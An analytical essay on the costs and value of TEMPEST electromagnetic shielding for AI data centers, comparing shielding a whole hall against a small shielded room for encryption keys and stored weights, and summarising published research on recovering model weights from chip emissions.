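A TEMPEST review would probably cost an AI lab a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time. Acting on the findings could cost far more: shielding an entire data hall might take $50 million to $160 million, and if the work kept a finished hall out of use, the delay could cost more than the shielding. A small shielded room for encryption keys and stored weights would cost only a few million dollars. The room looks like the best value because there is little public evidence that anyone could capture a large model's weights from outside a data center, while a key is so short that even a very slow leak could expose it.

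### The cost of being reviewed

Most of a lab's work in a review is gathering facts it already has about its equipment and building. The engineers who run the power and cooling know these facts best, and a lab can't easily spare them. Assuming the review takes six months of their combined time, at $400,000 per engineer per year including overheads, it would cost the lab $200,000. The true cost could be five times higher and still be trivial next to the cost of the hall.

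The wait for a CTTA is harder to estimate. The government doesn't seem to publish how many CTTAs it has or how long their reviews take. *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle*, by the security contractor Adamo Security, warns clients with classified projects that a CTTA's guidance "may take some time". A commercial site with unclassified weights would presumably be reviewed last.

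Agencies can't quickly add CTTAs, since each one needs three years of technical experience. But the AI industry wouldn't need many. Suppose 20 sites held the most valuable weights and reviewing each one took a CTTA six weeks. That would be 120 weeks of work, which three people could finish in a year. A department head who made AI data centers a priority could therefore fix the shortage by reassigning a few people.

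### Pricing the shielding

A full metal enclosure for a single-tenant hall 200 meters long, 100 meters wide and 10 meters high would have to cover the floor, the ceiling and all four walls, a total of 46,000 square meters. A room 20 meters square and 5 meters high would need only 1,200 square meters.

Public government prices for this work are old. The Air Force Civil Engineer Support Agency's *Historical Air Force Construction Cost Handbook* (2007) priced TEMPEST shielding at $503.75 per square meter of shield. Shielding that reduced the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion by 100 decibels cost exactly twice as much. Both prices include acceptance testing. In older military designs, the cheaper kind was thin steel sheet with clamped joints, which weakened signals by about 50 decibels, and the more expensive kind was welded plate. The price of the pulse shielding is a rough stand-in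 for the cost of meeting the SL5 draft's 100-decibel requirement.

A lab should find out early which grade of shielding the CTTA expects. Many SCIFs use foil between layers of drywall, but *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, in In Compliance Magazine, explains that foil installed this way can't meet the NSA's shielding specification. Meeting the specification requires metal on all six sides, special doors, filters and treated openings. Project documents sometimes cite both standards, so the builder has to guess which one applies.

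The 2007 prices also need updating. The Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) used $252.40 per square foot for an ordinary office building. The worked example in DoD's current pricing guide, *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026), uses $503 for a similar type of building. The buildings differ in size and the later figure may be out of date, so this is only a rough sign that prices have doubled since 2012. Multiplying the 2007 prices by two to three seems reasonable. The DoD guide also allows 9 percent for planning and design and 5 percent for contingencies.

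| Outcome of the review | Shield area | Cost at 2007 prices | Rough cost today | Share of a $4 billion hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasures | None | None | Staff time only | Close to zero |
| Shielded room for keys and stored weights | 1,200 m² | $0.6–1.2 million | $1.4–4.2 million | Up to 0.1% |
| Shielded hall | 46,000 m² | $23–46 million | $53–159 million | 1.3–4% |

The Army Corps' method gives a useful check because it works from floor area. In its model, TEMPEST shielding adds 70 percent of the price of an ordinary office building to the cost of a SCIF. At $503 per square foot, that comes to about $76 million for the hall and $1.5 million for the room, both within the ranges above.

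The hall could still cost more, because the Air Force's prices are for typical command and communications buildings. An AI hall needs much more electricity and cooling, so it needs more filters on its power lines. Its air ducts need waveguides, which are bundles of narrow metal tubes that let air through but block radio waves. Data links are easier to protect, because optical fiber with no metal in it doesn't conduct electrical signals. The *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, recommend such fiber to protect against electromagnetic pulses, and it helps against eavesdroppers for the same reason.

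Power filters are probably the biggest unknown. MIRI expects them to dominate the cost of parts for the enclosures it proposes but had trouble pricing them, because manufacturers mostly build them by hand, to order. Even filters sold for TEMPEST use typically let some low-frequency signals through. Pentagon estimators add as much as 30 percent for a unique and extremely complex design, which would raise the top of the range for the hall to about $207 million.

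The shield also needs upkeep. DAVIS Construction's guide *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) advises owners to leave room in the schedule for long material lead times, testing, and repairs if the shielding fails. Finding one bad seam in a 46,000-square-meter shell could take a while. Labs also replace their chips every few years, and each new generation may need bigger pipes or more power. Every new hole in the shield needs another filter or waveguide and another test.

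### When the fence is enough

The cheapest outcome is a finding that the inspectable space is already large enough. If the hall stands on its own land, a lab can improve its chances of getting that finding by putting a fence 100 meters out on every side. The fence would be 1,400 meters long. At the Air Force's 2007 price of $169.29 per meter for a seven-foot chain-link fence with barbed wire, it would cost about $240,000, or perhaps $500,000 to $700,000 today. The lab would also need about 30 acres of land and guards to patrol it, but it probably wants those anyway.

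Moving an eavesdropper from 10 meters away to 100 cuts the signal he receives by 20 decibels, while the thin steel shield cuts it by about 50. Distance therefore can't replace shielding if the signal at the wall is strong. The signal may be weak, though, and the lab can measure it before buying any steel. The fence also doesn't weaken signals carried by power lines and water pipes, so a CTTA might accept the perimeter and still ask for a few filters.

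### The price of delay

Suppose the hall and its chips cost $4 billion, enough for about 1,000 racks at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million each. If investors expect 10 percent a year on that money, every month the hall sits idle costs about $33 million. Two idle months would cost more than the low estimate for shielding the whole hall, and five would cost more than the high estimate.

The $33 million a month includes only the return on capital. The chips also lose value as better ones come out, and a lab that finishes a model three months late may lose customers to a competitor. For the most competitive labs, that loss could be much larger, but it is hard to estimate.

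A three-month delay after the chips arrive costs $100 million, but the same delay might cost nothing while the lab is still drawing up plans. The lab has spent little by then, and its architects can work on other parts of the building while the CTTA reads the drawings. In an example from Adamo Security, a CTTA asks for waveguides in the ventilation system after construction has started, and the builder may then face long delays or even a complete redesign. A lab that might ever want a review should therefore ask for it before it orders equipment.

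### New buildings and old ones

Shielding an existing hall costs more than shielding a new one, but construction prices explain less of the difference than one might expect. The Pentagon's estimators add a total of 8 to 35 percent for working in an occupied building, which covers measures such as dust protection, noise limits and night shifts. They also include the cost of tearing out the old work. In their example, replacing most of an office building's interior and utilities costs about two-thirds as much as a new building, even though the foundations, frame and outer walls stay.

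An extra 20 percent on a $100 million shield is $20 million. Shutting the hall for four months while workers lay a metal floor under the racks would cost $133 million. Shielding a quarter of the hall at a time and keeping the rest running might halve that loss, but the shield wouldn't give full protection until workers had closed the last seam.

BEST EMP Solutions' *Costs for Hardening against Attacks* shows the same pattern. It estimates that protection against electromagnetic attack costs 3 to 10 percent of the cost of a new facility, and 10 to more than 30 percent for an existing one. Because these estimates come from a vendor and concern attacks that damage equipment, the ratio between new and existing facilities is more useful than the percentages.

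A lab could also enclose the racks instead of shielding the building. MIRI estimates that parts for each group of eight racks, including a sheet-metal enclosure, filters, jammers and sensors, would cost $35,000 to $150,000. That comes to $4 million to $19 million for 1,000 racks, much less than a shielded hall. But MIRI assumes mass production for AI clusters around the world and leaves out guards and inspections. It designed the system for checking treaties, so the design allows leaks of up to a few thousand bits per second. That limit would protect a huge file of weights but not a key.

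The shielded room is the easiest thing to add later. The lab can build it in a spare corner or a separate building, test it, and then move the keys and stored weights in, all without stopping the training machines.

### Who would pay under each route

The legal routes differ in when the review happens and how much say the lab has over the findings, and both affect the cost. For most routes, no rule settles who pays, so the last column is a judgment about what the parties would probably agree to or a legislature would choose.

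| Route | Cost of the review | Countermeasures and delay | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Clearance costs, but normally no review of the commercial hall | None, unless the lab brings classified weights into the hall | The lab, which can include the cost in its contract price |
| CUI rules | Assessment fees, plus staff time if the agreement adds a CTTA | Whatever the agreement specifies | The lab, through its bid |
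| Pentagon contract clause | Staff time and a wait for a CTTA | Whatever the contracting officer orders, up to any agreed limit | The lab first, then the Pentagon if the price allows for it |
| Voluntary agreement | Staff time | Up to an agreed limit, on a schedule that suits the lab | The lab for construction, the agency for the CTTA |
| SL5 draft standard | Private testing, with no CTTA | Full shielding, whatever the site is like | The lab |
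| Export license | Staff time, and lost sales or staff access during the wait | Whatever the license requires | The lab |
| Lease of federal land | Staff time before construction | Part of the original design, so little delay | The developer or the lab, perhaps in return for lower rent |
| New law | Staff time, and possibly a fee | At the design stage for new halls, after a cost test for old ones | The lab for new halls, with government help for old ones |

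Under every route, the lab would normally bear the cost of delay unless it had negotiated otherwise. Officials who order countermeasures therefore have little financial reason to hurry or to choose the cheaper fix. The spending limit and deadline that a lab would want in a Pentagon contract would also help under the other routes. Because delay would cost $33 million a month, the deadline could be worth more than the spending limit.

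The export route could be the most expensive, even though the building work would be the same as for the other routes. A lab that can't sell abroad or let its foreign engineers work until a CTTA has visited might lose more in a week than the shielded room costs.

### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

Academic researchers have shown that AI chips leak information about a model's weights. They record a chip's electromagnetic field many times while it multiplies known inputs by an unknown weight. They then predict how much energy the chip would use for each possible value of the weight and see which prediction best matches the recordings.

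BarraCUDA (2025) used this method to recover weights from an edge GPU, a small processor for devices such as robots and cameras. The attack required physical access to the device, a probe right next to the chip, and millions of recordings. It targeted the chip's general-purpose circuits, which large AI models use less than the circuits specialized for multiplying matrices.

A year later, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reported an attack on the specialized circuits of another edge device, the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. With a probe just above the bare chip, the team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny image-recognition network, using at most a few hundred thousand recordings per weight. They made the problem manageable by choosing inputs so that each result depended on a single weight. They note that this technique doesn't work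 on language models, which first convert text into fixed internal numbers.

They then tried from a distance, with an antenna 25 centimeters from the chip and later one meter away behind glass. The target was an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card, running a version of Meta's Llama model with about one billion weights. Even at one meter, they could detect a faint trace of individual weights after 2 million recordings. For this test, they assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a group and ranked the 5,106 plausible values for the eighth. The correct value came first in one trial, fifth in another and twelfth in a third.

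Horvath and colleagues describe the distant attack as a proof of concept and write that "exploiting it is not yet practical". A working data center would be a much harder target. Thousands of chips run side by side inside metal racks, and their signals overlap. Even with no walls in between, an antenna at a fence 100 meters away would receive one ten-thousandth of the power it would receive at one meter. The largest models also have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and the researchers were looking for one weight at a time, with most of the neighboring weights already known.

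The threat should not be dismissed, because a foreign intelligence service can afford better equipment and may know unpublished methods. If the lab sells access to its model, the attacker can send it known inputs continuously. The number of recordings the attack needed also fell from millions to a few hundred thousand in about a year. And the attacker may not need the whole model. Many companies adapt an open model by training a small add-on file, and someone who already has the open model needs only that file.

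The greatest danger may be an antenna inside the building. A dishonest technician could hide a receiver behind a rack, or a spy could rent space in the next room of a shared facility. Either would be about as close as the researchers were. Searches and background checks would do more against a hidden receiver than a shield around the hall, which would make it harder for the device to transmit by radio but wouldn't stop it from recording.

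Horvath and colleagues conclude that metal shielding would stop attackers from capturing the weights from a distance, without any changes to the software. For a probe next to the chip, they suggest hiding the calculations, for example by shuffling their order. It is unclear whether a whole hall needs shielding, because someone outside might not be able to capture the weights even without it.

### Why keys matter more than bulk weights

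Copying a terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 250 years at 1,000 bits per second, while copying a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

The rate of 1,000 bits per second is about the speed a program reached in an experiment MIRI cites, where it sent data out along a computer's power line by varying how hard the processor worked. That attack requires someone to plant the program first. An eavesdropper who relies on unintended signals would need many recordings to work out a key, so a quarter of a second is the best case for the attacker. But an hour or a month would still be quick enough if the key stayed in use that long.

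A 10-megabyte add-on file for an open model would take about 22 hours to leak at 1,000 bits per second. Labs that adapt open models may therefore be more vulnerable to a slow leak than labs that build their own, although their files are worth less.

A key is useless without the encrypted weights, but labs make many encrypted copies for backups and for moving models between sites. They guard these copies less closely because the encryption is supposed to protect them. Someone who has quietly collected an encrypted backup needs only the key. Cryptographic hardware is also an established target. Horvath and colleagues cite earlier attacks on a standard encryption method, carried out from beyond the chip's immediate surroundings.

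The main argument for the small room is that a lab can spend a few million dollars to protect the information an eavesdropper could realistically capture. The master keys and the machines that store the weights fit into 400 square meters, while the chips that use the weights fill the hall.

The room can't protect every key, because the chips in the hall also need keys to decrypt the weights before using them. A key that leaks from the hall is as useful to a thief as one that leaks from the room. The lab can limit the damage by keeping its master keys in the room and giving the hall only temporary keys, each of which decrypts a small part of the model. It can also split a master key between several machines, so that a leak from one reveals nothing useful. Thiergart and colleagues suggest the same split for another reason, so that no single employee can use a key. These changes are mostly software,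 so they would probably cost less than any of the shielding.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

The Pentagon has overspent on TEMPEST before. In 1986, the General Accounting Office reported that the department was spending an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars a year on TEMPEST without adequately evaluating whether the countermeasures were needed. That spending was meant to protect classified information at the height of the Cold War, when monitors leaked far more readable signals than AI chips do. A lab that shielded its data hall without first measuring its emissions would repeat the mistake at its own expense.

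A skeptic would say that labs should fix their networks and vet their staff first. A hacker who gets into the right server can copy the weights in hours from another continent, and an employee with the right access can simply copy them. Neither needs an antenna or 2 million recordings. For the price of shielding one hall, a lab could hire 130 to 400 security engineers for a year at $400,000 each, and they could protect all of its sites. Unlike a steel wall, which only blocks electromagnetic signals, network defenses can also change as attackers change.

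This argument seems right for most labs today. A thief will usually take the easiest way in, so shielding the hall adds little while a lab's network is easier to enter than its emissions are to decode. The argument gets weaker as the other defenses improve. If a lab cut its most valuable machines off from outside networks and limited what any employee could copy, a determined foreign intelligence service would start to look at harder methods, including decoding emissions.

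The best argument against waiting is that a data hall is hard to shield once it is running, which is why Thiergart and colleagues favor building countermeasures in from the start. If the first evidence of a practical attack arrives in 2029, a lab that waited may have to choose between running an exposed hall and shutting it for months to shield it.

Suppose that shielding a new hall costs $100 million, and that adding the same shield later costs $120 million plus four months of lost use, or about $253 million in all. By this rough calculation, shielding the hall now has the lower expected cost if the lab thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that it will eventually need the shield. If the lab expects to empty the hall anyway when it replaces its chips, it could add the shield then and avoid most of the lost time, so the chance would have to be over 80 percent. Neither threshold includes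 the harm from a theft before the shield is added, which would favor building early.

On the public evidence, a 40 percent chance seems too high for a hall that stands alone, far from its fence. It seems more plausible for a hall in a city, with a public road or another company's offices on the other side of the wall, where the lab can't add more distance.

A cheaper option is for a lab to install only part of the shield when it builds a new hall. It can lay the metal floor before the racks go in and bring all the power, water and fiber through the wall at one place. Workers could add the walls and ceiling later without moving any racks. The floor is less than half of the shield's area, so it might cost $23 million to $35 million at the lower grade of shielding.
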